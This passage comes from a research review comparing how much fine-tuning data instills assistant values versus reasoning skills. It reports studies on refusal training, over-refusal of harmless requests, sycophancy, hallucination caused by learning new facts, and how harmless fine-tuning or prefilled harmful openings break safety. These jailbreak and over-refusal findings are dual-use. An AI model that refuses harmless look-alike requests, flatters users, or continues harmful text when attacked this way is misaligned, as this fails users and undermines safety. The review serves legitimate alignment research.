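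The researchers then had GPT-4o check every incorrect answer for format errors and reasoning errors. After 100 training examples, the model had mostly stopped making format errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. They also report that the total number of mistakes followed reasoning errors more closely than format errors, though they compared only four versions of the model, and the difference was small for mathematics.

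They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's thousand examples and another on a thousand examples from the task itself, then used GPT-4o to judge which model's answers were better.

| Task | Correct, LIMA data | Correct, task data | Judge prefers LIMA model | Judge prefers task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Questions needing several steps | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

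In mathematics, the LIMA-trained model was right only a third as often as the comparison model, yet the judge preferred its chatty answers more than 80% of the time. On the other task, the judge preferred the more accurate model, so style doesn't always mislead it.

The LIMA and URIAL experiments relied mainly on people's or a language model's opinions of the answers, whereas AIME has an answer key. If researchers also graded mathematics by opinion, LIMA's thousand examples would seem to have taught it very well. Values may therefore seem easier to instill than reasoning skills partly because their tests are easier to do well on.

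*LIMIT* (2023), an earlier study of fine-tuning, found a similar split. Models trained on LIMA's thousand examples did better than models trained on larger instruction datasets when GPT-4 was the judge, but worse on standard benchmarks. Training on a thousand examples chosen to resemble the benchmarks gave benchmark results as good as training on the full set of 56,200. Combining the two small datasets improved results on both kinds of test. So a small dataset can improve benchmark scores as well as GPT-4's ratings, provided its examples suit the test.

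Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue, in reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, that saturation is the wrong test, because a model can need little information to reach a high score but could need any amount, however large, to gain the last few points. Even their longest programs hardly raised Olmo3-32B above 78.4% on grade-school mathematics, and they suspect that reaching the top score would take considerably more information.

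The two findings are compatible, and which one matters depends on the score a developer needs. The reply is persuasive for mathematics, since a program that solves 78% of problems can be useful. It is less persuasive for values, because people expect far more than 78% honesty. If an assistant faces a million temptations to deceive and resists 99% of them, it still deceives 10,000 times. Most of the effort of instilling values may therefore go into the last few percentage points, which are the hardest to gain.

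### Bringing out an ability or adding one

LIMO's results depend heavily on what the model had learned before fine-tuning. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size pretrained on less and lower-quality mathematics, on the same 817 examples. It then scored 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. Qwen2.5 scored higher on both tests before it was trained on any of the examples.

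Ye and colleagues point out that newer models are pretrained on a great deal of mathematics. They put Llama 3's mathematical text at 3.7 trillion tokens, about twice as much as Llama 2's entire training data. Developers can also save mathematics and worked reasoning for the last part of pretraining. A count of fine-tuning examples leaves out all this earlier training on the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduced this problem by mostly using models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, and still found that very short programs were enough for large gains.

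Reinforcement learning raises the question more sharply, because the model learns from its own attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, a hundred attempts will include a correct solution 87% of the time. Training that raises the success rate to 80% makes the model far more useful, but only by making it find more often a solution it could already find. If the initial rate were one in a billion, the model could not have solved the problem in practice, and most people would call the result a new ability, even though the two cases differ only in degree.

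The method that Wang and colleagues used works best on problems the model can sometimes solve. For each copy of a problem, the model writes eight solutions, and each solution gets the weight

(its reward − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If one of the eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4, so the right one becomes more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing about which solution was better. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they trained on one problem at a time. The model almost never earned a reward on two of the problems, one because its answer key was wrong and the other because it was too hard. Training on these problems raised the model's MATH500 score to only 54.0% and 45.0%, respectively, while the other problems in the comparison raised it to between 64%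 and 74%.

A long training run can achieve more than a single step suggests, because a model that has learned to solve easier problems may start to succeed at harder ones it had almost never solved, and then get rewards for those as well. Small experiments can't show how far this goes. The 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained in 2026 had little room for new mathematics, so elicitation is the natural explanation for their result. That explanation may not hold for a run with thousands of times more compute, which is why Lambert applies it mainly to light post-training.

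Muennighoff and colleagues had the original Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answer each question up to 64 times and took its most common answer, but this didn't match the fine-tuned model's performance. The examples might have added something, or the original model might have found some correct answers too rarely for them to win the vote. A correct answer that appears in 2% of attempts will almost always lose to a more common wrong one.

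### Small datasets beside large training runs

Models fine-tuned on the small datasets did not match the best models of their time. In the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4%, while s1 reached 56.7% with the added "Wait". Fine-tuning s1 took about 7 GPU-hours. Lambert puts R1's reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 21,000 times as many. R1 also has a much larger base model, so not all of its lead comes from this training.

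DeepSeek's distilled model is closer to a like-for-like comparison. It is also a 32B Qwen model, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples without reinforcement learning of its own, and it scored 72.6%. Muennighoff and colleagues' thousand examples raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct from 26.7% to 50.0%, a gain of 23 points. DeepSeek's model scored another 23 points higher, with 800 times as many examples. The two datasets had different teachers, R1 and Gemini, so their size may not account for all of that difference. Muennighoff and colleagues leave open whether a better thousand examples could match DeepSeek's result.

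These large runs are the best evidence that skills take more training than values. Developers ran them because a few hundred examples were not enough to reach the scores they wanted. But the amount of training needed to raise mathematics scores from 50% to 80% does not show how much is needed to make a model reliably honest under pressure. The right comparison is between LIMA's 13 refusals, which produced safe answers to 6 of 10 malicious requests, and LIMO's 817 problems, which also produced a model that failed about four times in ten.

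### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on values and one on reasoning skills, with the same amount of data measured in tokens or bits rather than examples. The same people, or the same teacher model, would write both datasets. Researchers would grade both models against fixed answers rather than a judge's preferences.

The tests would also have to be equally hard. One way to put them on the same scale is to measure how much of the possible improvement a dataset achieves:

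share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (highest possible score − score before).

LIMO raised the AIME score from 16.5 to 57.1 out of 100, closing 49% of the gap to a perfect score. Lin and colleagues' eight-example prompt raised Llama-2-7B's safety grade from 1.57 to 4.97 out of 5, closing 99% of the gap. By this measure, harmlessness looks much easier to instill than mathematical skill, but most of the requests in the safety test gave the model no reason to comply, while the AIME problems were written to be hard for talented students.

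Researchers could make the test of values harder by choosing situations the way Ye and colleagues chose problems. They could collect situations in which honesty or care for others conflicts with an instruction or a reward, try them on strong assistants, and keep those the assistants usually handle badly. If the untrained model behaved well in 16.5% of them, it would start at the same score on both tests. The researchers could then measure how much data it takes to close half the gap on each.

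None of the experiments described here does this. Vergara-Browne and colleagues come closest, because they measured mathematics and instruction following on the same base model, Olmo3-7B, in the same unit and with automatic grading. The model's best scores were almost equal, at 67.6% for mathematics and 68.5% for instruction following, but instruction following took about five times as many bits. If following instructions counts as good assistant behavior, this is evidence against the view that behavior takes less to instill than skill.

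This evidence is weak, however. The researchers had to generate their own training examples for instruction following, and better examples might have made the second program shorter. A model can also obey the rules in that test without being honest or kind.

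## Which assistant properties small datasets instill

People expect an assistant to follow instructions and refuse to help criminals. They also expect it to notice harm that a request doesn't spell out, admit when it doesn't know something, and disagree with users who are wrong. A few hundred examples can teach a model some of these properties quite well, but others have proved much harder.

### Form and refusals

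A model fine-tuned on a small dataset learns the form of an answer first. Raghavendra and colleagues found that 100 examples removed most format errors, and LIMA's 1,000 examples were enough to give a base model a consistent tone and get it to answer single requests.

Teaching a model to refuse openly harmful requests takes about as little data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 20,000 of Alpaca's examples. They gave it malicious instructions, such as a request for ways to make money while breaking the law, and judged 44 of the first 50 answers unsafe. They trained other copies with 100 to 2,000 safety examples mixed in. Each safety example paired a harmful instruction with a safe answer by GPT-3.5 Turbo, usually a refusal. Even 100 of these examples made the answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them much less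 harmful. Scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a similar experiment with Llama 2 7B, using harmful prompts rewritten as jailbreaks. Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to about 58% of these prompts. The rate fell to 39% with 100 randomly chosen examples, 14% with 250 and 7% with 1,000, so most of the drop came from the first 250. Choosing the examples carefully helped most when there were few of them. With 150 examples, using only refusals and spreading them over different kinds of harm lowered the rate from 27% to 20%, but with 1,000, doing so changed the rate by less than a percentage point.

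### Refusing too much

Models trained to refuse also turn down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" When Bianchi and colleagues used 2,000 safety examples in training, their model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 such prompts. The researchers suspect the training data contained too few prompts of this kind.

A measure that covers both kinds of request is

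separation = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused.

A model that refuses everything has a separation of zero.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 2% of openly harmful requests, but it fully answered only 40% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. For example, it declined to explain how to blow up a balloon. Its separation, the share of harmful requests it did not comply with minus the share of harmless ones it did not fully answer, was therefore 98 − 60 = 38 points.

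The researchers then removed the stock apology from the 256 answers and kept the reasons for refusing. The model answered 65% of the look-alikes and still complied with only 2% to 6% of the harmful requests. When the reasons named the requested act, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", instead of referring to "this kind of behavior", it answered 75% of the look-alikes and complied with 4% to 5% of the harmful requests, a separation of about 70 points. Kim and Kim think stock apologies teach a model to react to alarming words. Rewriting the answers without adding any nearly doubled the separation, so the number of examples alone is a poor guide to what a dataset will teach.

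*Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which developers trained a model to refuse harmful political prompts. Its unsafe answers on broader safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%. If every safe answer to a harmful prompt counts as a refusal, the gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts shrank from 72 percentage points to 26, so the model became worse at telling when to refuse.

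Adding pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts made refusals more selective. On new pairs, refusals of harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmful ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 59 points to 84. However, the developers started from about 40,000 prompts, so this is evidence more about which examples to choose than about how few are enough.

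### Less obvious harm

Refusals learned from openly harmful requests carry over only partly to disguised ones, as LIMA's answers showed. The Llama model that Kim and Kim trained on full refusals complied with 2% of openly harmful requests but failed on 11% to 27% of prompts in four jailbreak-like tests.

Even the grammatical form of training prompts can affect a model's safety. Bianchi and colleagues rewrote questions such as "How do I break into a house?" as instructions to write a guide to doing it. The model complied with harmful instructions more often when trained on the original questions than when trained on the rewritten versions.

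They also compared the opinions models stated with what they would write on instruction. When asked whether violence against women is a migrant issue, even the model without safety examples tended to disagree. But the models could still produce unsafe answers when told to write a reason why it is one. The model could already state the acceptable opinion, but it needed safety examples to apply that opinion when somebody asked for the opposite.

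Some requests are dangerous even though the user means no harm. One of Bianchi and colleagues' test instructions asked the model to explain why putting a potato in a car's exhaust pipe reduces pollution. Models trained on more safety examples complied with such instructions less often. But the researchers counted only answers that began with "No" or an apology as refusals, so the result doesn't show whether the models recognized the danger.

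### How learning new facts causes errors

Honesty poses a separate problem because training answers can contain facts the model doesn't know. OpenAI's John Schulman and others suggested that such answers teach a model to make things up, since it practices stating things it has no grounds to believe.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short-answer questions, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collected 170 answers per question, and counted the fact as unknown if none was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets about six times the size of LIMA, with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

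The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. The damage came as it learned the rest. Over all the training runs, accuracy in percent was roughly

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole dataset. If half the examples are unknown, learning them all should cost 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

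Training only on unknown facts did the most damage. At the early stopping point, the model still correctly answered 96% of the questions whose answers it had reliably known before fine-tuning, but after 50 passes it correctly answered 56%. A small dataset can cause the same problem because developers often train on it for many passes, as Zhou and colleagues did.

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model had picked up a general habit of answering without grounds. Consistent with this, learning unknown facts about one kind of subject also made it worse at unrelated questions. But later experiments point to a different main cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts and varied the names in them, which shouldn't matter if the model is learning a general habit of guessing. After learning many facts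 such as that a place called Bergadena is in Greece, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It forgot almost nothing when the places had random codes for names, even after a million new facts.

This suggests that new facts mostly interfere with what the model has stored about similar names. It also counts against the idea that the model runs out of storage capacity. It doesn't entirely rule out a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only when a name looks like a code.

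*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines the internals of models trained on invented biographies. When every training fact of one type, such as which university each person attended, was new, accuracy on questions about that type of fact fell by more than half, even for people the model had already learned about. The model also gave less weight to the person's name and more to the rest of the question. The errors spread mainly through shared wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, compared with 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

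Developers can prevent much of this damage. Dang and colleagues ended training with a few facts the model already knew, and even a 5% share of such facts helped considerably. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from its earlier predictions, which cut the loss of accuracy on known facts from about 15 points to 2. They also fine-tuned a model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, which mix new facts with ordinary instructions. Standard training lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, and the penalty reduced that drop to 1.7 points without lowering the quality of the answers.

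### Admitting ignorance

Protecting a model's existing knowledge doesn't teach it to admit ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues tried to teach this by changing the training answer to "I don't know" for every question the model couldn't already answer. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Out of 100 questions, that makes about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 admissions of ignorance. With the original training answers, it would have got 43 right and 57 wrong. Most people would accept about 7 fewer right answers to avoid about 35 wrong ones.

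They also cite a finding by Kang and others that a fine-tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions much as the unfamiliar questions in its training examples were answered. So the examples affect what a model does when it lacks the answer, even if interference explains most of its mistakes about facts it had previously learned.

Training a model to abstain, or decline to answer, in one subject doesn't reliably make it abstain in others. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work that found this, and that found further fine-tuning could wear the ability away. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that developers had tuned to abstain when they lacked the information to answer. After tuning, one 7B model correctly declined 89.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.0%, but it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones, down from at least 78.7%. The gap between its rates of declining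 unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from at least 35.7 points to 32.4. As with the political refusals, tuning made the model decline more often without making it better at separating the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

According to *AbstentionBench* (2025), even the best models of the time struggled to abstain on most of its datasets, and increasing model size didn't help.

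Teaching a model to admit what it doesn't know is difficult partly because the right examples depend on the model. Every model should refuse to help a burglar, but "I don't know" is an honest answer only from a model that doesn't know. A developer therefore can't simply reuse a dataset built for another model, and checking what a model knows takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort their questions by how well the model knew the answers.

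### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users and tell them what they want to hear. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured it in three open models at each stage of training. The average scores before and after supervised fine-tuning were:

| Test | Base model | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% |
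| Flatters or avoids challenging a user who asks for advice | 47.2% | 78.3% |
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8% | 54.9% |

Fine-tuning made the models better at defending a correct answer, though they still gave in more than half the time. On the other two tests, it made them more sycophantic. The base models' scores are less reliable because the researchers had to leave out incoherent answers.

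The experiment suggests that adding more ordinary examples won't remove sycophancy, but these models were fine-tuned on full-size datasets, so it doesn't show what a thousand examples would do. Yang and colleagues also found an internal direction linked to sycophancy in each model, and the four datasets that activated it most strongly were all used for supervised fine-tuning. Friendly answers often affirm the user, so examples that teach a pleasant tone may also teach flattery.

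Developers can train a model against sycophancy with examples of the opposite behavior. *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025) describes a dataset of 11,190 dialogues in which a user gives misleading feedback and the model explains and repeats the correct answer. That is about eleven times as many examples as LIMA has, though a smaller set might also have worked. All the dialogues are based on a single set of science questions, so none show the model disagreeing with a user about the user's conduct or politics.

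LIMA learned to follow a conversation much better from 30 dialogues, but keeping to a position over a long conversation is harder. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmark on which models' tendency to change their stance over several turns depended strongly on their post-training. This makes training a plausible remedy but doesn't establish how many examples it would need.

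Bianchi and colleagues tested refusals with single requests in English. Their results don't show whether training on a few hundred refusals would also work in Hindi, or whether a model with a system prompt limiting it to cooking would stay on that topic when a user insisted on another. LIMO's mathematical training carried over to Chinese, but if refusals carry over imperfectly from questions to instructions in English, they may not carry over to another language.

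### Closeness to values or lack of examples

Admitting ignorance, disagreeing with a user and noticing hidden harm are closer to what people mean by values than a polite tone is. Small datasets instill these properties more weakly, which supports the view that a little data can instill only outward behavior.

The weak properties might instead be rarer in the training examples. LIMA had only 13 refusals among its thousand examples. Training on pairs of similar harmful and harmless prompts made a model much better at telling them apart, as one would expect if such examples had been missing. But rarity doesn't explain sycophancy well, which rose as models trained on more examples. It also doesn't explain why a model tuned specifically to abstain got no better at recognizing when it should.

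For all the weak properties, the right response depends on something the request's wording doesn't settle, such as what the user intends, whether the user is right, or what the model knows. A model can learn a format or a stock refusal without judging any of these. The same division appears in mathematics, where format errors disappear much sooner than reasoning errors. So these properties may be hard to instill because they require judgment about each case, whether or not they are values.

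Researchers could test this by writing 500 examples for each property, along with 500 similar cases that call for the opposite response, and measuring how well the fine-tuned model distinguishes the two kinds in new cases. If every property improved about equally, rarity would be the better explanation.

| Property | Data used | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | About 100 examples | Errors of reasoning continue |
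| Tone and single requests | About 1,000 examples | A good manner can hide mistakes |
| Refusing openly harmful requests | 250 to 1,000 safety examples added to general ones | Refuses many harmless look-alikes |
| Answering harmless look-alikes | 256 safety examples with specific reasons | Still fails to answer a quarter fully |
| Recognizing disguised harm | 256 ordinary safety examples | Fails on 11% to 27% of jailbreak-style prompts |
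| Admitting ignorance | About 3,000 answers of "I don't know" | Carries over poorly to other subjects |
| Resisting flattery | Minimum unknown; one dataset has 11,190 dialogues | Ordinary fine-tuning can make it worse |
| Long conversations | 30 dialogues to keep following the prompt | May still give up a correct position |
| System prompts under pressure, other languages | Unknown | Unknown |

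## How deep the change goes and whether it lasts

Researchers usually test an assistant soon after fine-tuning it, so a good score doesn't show how much of the model has changed or how long the change will last. They can measure depth by how far into an answer the tuned model's predictions still differ from the base model's, or by which parts of the network have to change to produce the new behavior. To test whether the change lasts, they can train the model further on other data and measure how much of the new behavior remains.

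### What a new output layer can do

A language model does most of its work in a stack of layers that turn the text so far into a list of numbers h. The output layer, a single matrix W, then turns h into a score for every possible next token:

scores = W · h.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) define superficial knowledge as what a base model can gain from changes to its output layer, W, alone. The other layers stay the same, so the model processes the text as before and only chooses its words differently. The researchers trained a new output layer for the base version of Llama 2 to match the chat version's next-token probabilities. The table gives the results for the 7B model. The last column is the share of answers that were both true and informative on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

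| Version of Llama-2-7B | Unsafe answers | Grade-school mathematics | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66% | 3.7% | 34% |
| Fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 84% | 5.8% | 42% |
| Base model with the URIAL prompt | 7% | 4.9% | 41% |
| Base model with new output layer | 0% | 14.0% | 66% |
| Chat version | 0% | 23.0% | 68% |

The new layer eliminated unsafe and toxic answers but produced only about half of the chat version's gain in mathematics. It nearly matched the chat version's truthfulness with this model, but the 13B model reached only 55%, compared with the chat version's 71%. LIMA's examples made the base model less safe, probably because they taught it to answer requests and included only 13 refusals.

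The new output layer got the model to lay out the steps of a problem but did not make it add reliably. In one problem, the model had to find the total price of three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it worked out the cost of each item correctly, as the chat version did, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

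The safety result also implies that the base model already represents much of what makes a request harmful. A new output layer can make a model refuse dangerous requests and still answer arithmetic problems only if h already differs between the two. Similarly, the single layer added to a reward model works because the layers below it have already done most of the computation.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reject this definition. They consider a change superficial if it takes little information, wherever in the network it occurs. Llama-2-7B's output layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which occupy some 260 megabytes at 16 bits each. That is over a thousand times the estimated size of LIMA's dataset. By contrast, the 13 numbers that Morris and colleagues trained fit in 26 bytes but affected the whole network, so Chen and colleagues' definition would count that change as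 deep. Neither the location of a change nor its size determines whether the resulting behavior will last.

### The first few tokens of a refusal

Lin and colleagues found that tuned and base models disagree most at the start of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, show that refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%, even though the model had no safety training.

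They then did the reverse, giving the chat model the opening of a harmful answer. Without that opening, it almost never answered harmfully, but it continued harmfully in 42% of cases when given 5 tokens and in 57% when given 40. Its predictions were much closer to the base model's after the opening than within it.

A model can make an entire harmful answer improbable by changing only the first token, because

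P(answer) = P(first token) × P(rest of answer, given first token).

If training lowers the probability that a model begins a harmful answer from 50% to 0.1%, the probability that it gives the whole answer might fall from 45% to 0.09%. But the model would still have a 90% chance of finishing a harmful answer once it had begun one.

Qi and colleagues think ordinary training does little to teach a model more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful openings from which it could learn to recover.

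As a remedy, they wrote 256 of the missing examples, in which the answer begins harmfully, for up to 100 tokens, and then turns into a refusal. In half of the training draws they left out the harmful opening, so the model was also trained on ordinary refusals. They mixed in harmless instructions with the chat model's original answers to keep its other behavior the same.

After this training, the model continued a harmful opening only 2.8% of the time when the opening was 5 tokens long, and 4.5% when it was 40. Its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also resisted two other kinds of jailbreak better, though one still succeeded 18% of the time. So a small dataset can produce a deeper change if it contains the right situations.

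### Deep alignment as incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that training affects the beginning of an answer more strongly because the first tokens influence everything that follows, so the weights that shape them get a learning signal from every later token. A late token provides a signal mainly about itself. Safety training would then leave the later part of an answer partly unlearned.

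One study treats tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than the tuned model does as signs of unfinished training, and calls them base-favored. At the start of an answer, about 45 of the 100 most likely tokens were base-favored in harmful contexts, compared with 30 in harmless ones. Later in the answer, the figures were 35 and 25. Most of the base-favored tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

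These counts are hard to interpret. Probabilities must sum to 1, so a tuned model that makes some tokens more probable must make others less probable. Base-favored tokens would therefore exist even after perfect training. The counts also decrease later in the answer, where learning should be least complete according to the theory.

A better test is whether acting on these tokens helps. At each step, the researchers lowered a base-favored token's score by

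α × (base model's score − tuned model's score),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This reduced harmful continuations of a supplied opening from 47.5% to 0.2% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and most benchmark scores changed by less than two points. They then trained the same tendency into four models, using 330 harmful requests with answers. Harmful continuations fell from 90.1% to 14.8% for Llama 3.1 and from 85.9% to 44.3% for Qwen2.5. With Llama 2, the method left 0.5%, about the same as the 0.8% the researchers got using Qi and colleagues' approach.

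Both explanations could be partly right. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that missing examples matter a great deal, since adding 256 of them had a large effect under the usual training objective. Bach and colleagues also trained on harmful answers, so their results don't isolate the effect of the weak learning signal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages can help too. Staged training suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

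### How harmless training weakens refusals

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant for a particular job, such as summarizing conversations. This can weaken its refusals even if the training data contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. Unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 6% to 75%, and for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 7% to 64%.

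Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. After 256 safety examples, the Llama model gave no unsafe answers, but fine-tuning it on the same 100 harmless examples raised its rate of unsafe answers to 86%. After 10,000 safety examples, about forty times as many, the rate still rose to 60%.

One possible cause is that a few of the harmless examples push the weights in the same direction as harmful ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the 100 examples that did so least, as ranked by two different methods. The share of unsafe answers still rose to between 53% and 71%, so such examples can't be the whole cause.

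But the damage depends heavily on how developers fine-tune. When Guo and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, the original Llama model gave unsafe answers only 2% of the time after 100 examples, but 45% after 5,000. Their full fine-tuning also harmed other abilities. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qi and colleagues found much smaller effects with other data. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on conversation summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, and training on grade-school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%.

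Qi and colleagues could prevent most of this by protecting the first five tokens of each answer. Their method gives each training token the weight

2 / (1 + R^β),

where R is the token's probability now divided by its probability before fine-tuning. At first R is 1, so the weight is 1 and training proceeds normally. Once a token has become ten times as probable, β = 2 reduces its weight to 0.02, while β = 0.1 reduces it only to 0.89. The researchers used β = 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. After training on summaries, the protected model gave harmful answers 3.2% of the time instead of 23.4%, and its summaries were almost as good. In mathematics it paid a price, scoring 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

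### Ten examples, or one

Restoring refusals can be as easy as removing them. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring unsafe answers down to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Starting each answer with an apology, with no further training, lowered the rate of unsafe answers from 86% to 35% for the model first trained on 256 safety examples, and from 60% to 2% for the one first trained on 10,000.

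In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals by training for ten passes on a single example, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines in two short sentences. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered.

| Model | Harmless fine-tuning data | Before | After fine-tuning | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
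| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Conversation summaries | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Database queries | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Conversation summaries | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Conversation summaries | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Database queries | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer. The models kept nearly all the skill they had gained from fine-tuning. A single example also restored much of the safety lost when models were deliberately fine-tuned to stop refusing requests.

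As with the single mathematics problem, finding the one example took work. The researchers chose it from 256 candidates with an algorithm that compared the repaired model with the original. The result is still striking because the example mentions only one kind of harm and the test covered 11.

Zhang and colleagues explain it by looking at the direction in which a refusal example changes the weights. Twenty directions accounted for 86% to 95% of the change in each part of the network, and most of them were shared with the average over all 256 candidates. Different refusal examples therefore change a model in nearly the same way, so examples after the first add little. In their tests, more safety examples improved safety little further and started to reduce the skills gained from fine-tuning.

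### Drifting back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, think refusals are fragile because a model tends to return to what it learned in pretraining. They compare it to springs of different stiffness joined end to end. If someone pulls on them, the stiffest spring stretches least. In the model, a large dataset acts like a stiff spring:

size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ the same for every dataset.

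Ji and colleagues predict that if the pretraining text is a million times larger than the fine-tuning data, new training should disturb the model's fit to the fine-tuning data about a million times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. Their derivation assumes the model learns all the datasets together, whereas developers train on one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which they list as the theory's main limitation.

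In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each copy to imitate another's answers. Imitating an earlier copy was easier than imitating a later one in all 27 comparisons, although the difference was sometimes tiny (a loss of 0.1719 against 0.1721).

In another experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models that had seen more positive reviews started out more positive, but they lost that positivity faster during the second round of training and ended up more negative. A test of safe conversation showed a similar pattern. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining, so scaling up may not make fine-tuned behavior more durable.

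A return to pretraining explains a fast drop better than it explains why the models that had been most positive ended up the most negative. Models returning to the same starting point should have ended up about equally positive. Guo and colleagues' results also don't fit neatly, because the model trained on 10,000 safety examples lost less of its safety than the one trained on 256. Their later training data were harmless rather than opposed to the earlier training, which may explain why their results differ.

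### Two readings of cheap recovery

If one refusal can restore what fine-tuning took away, the model may never have lost the underlying value. There is evidence that something survived. Guo and colleagues measured which words each layer of the network favored just before the first token of an answer. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew faster and ended up stronger. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports something similar within harmful answers. When researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, the model's internal state distinguished harmful text from harmless text, more clearly the longer the answer had gone on.

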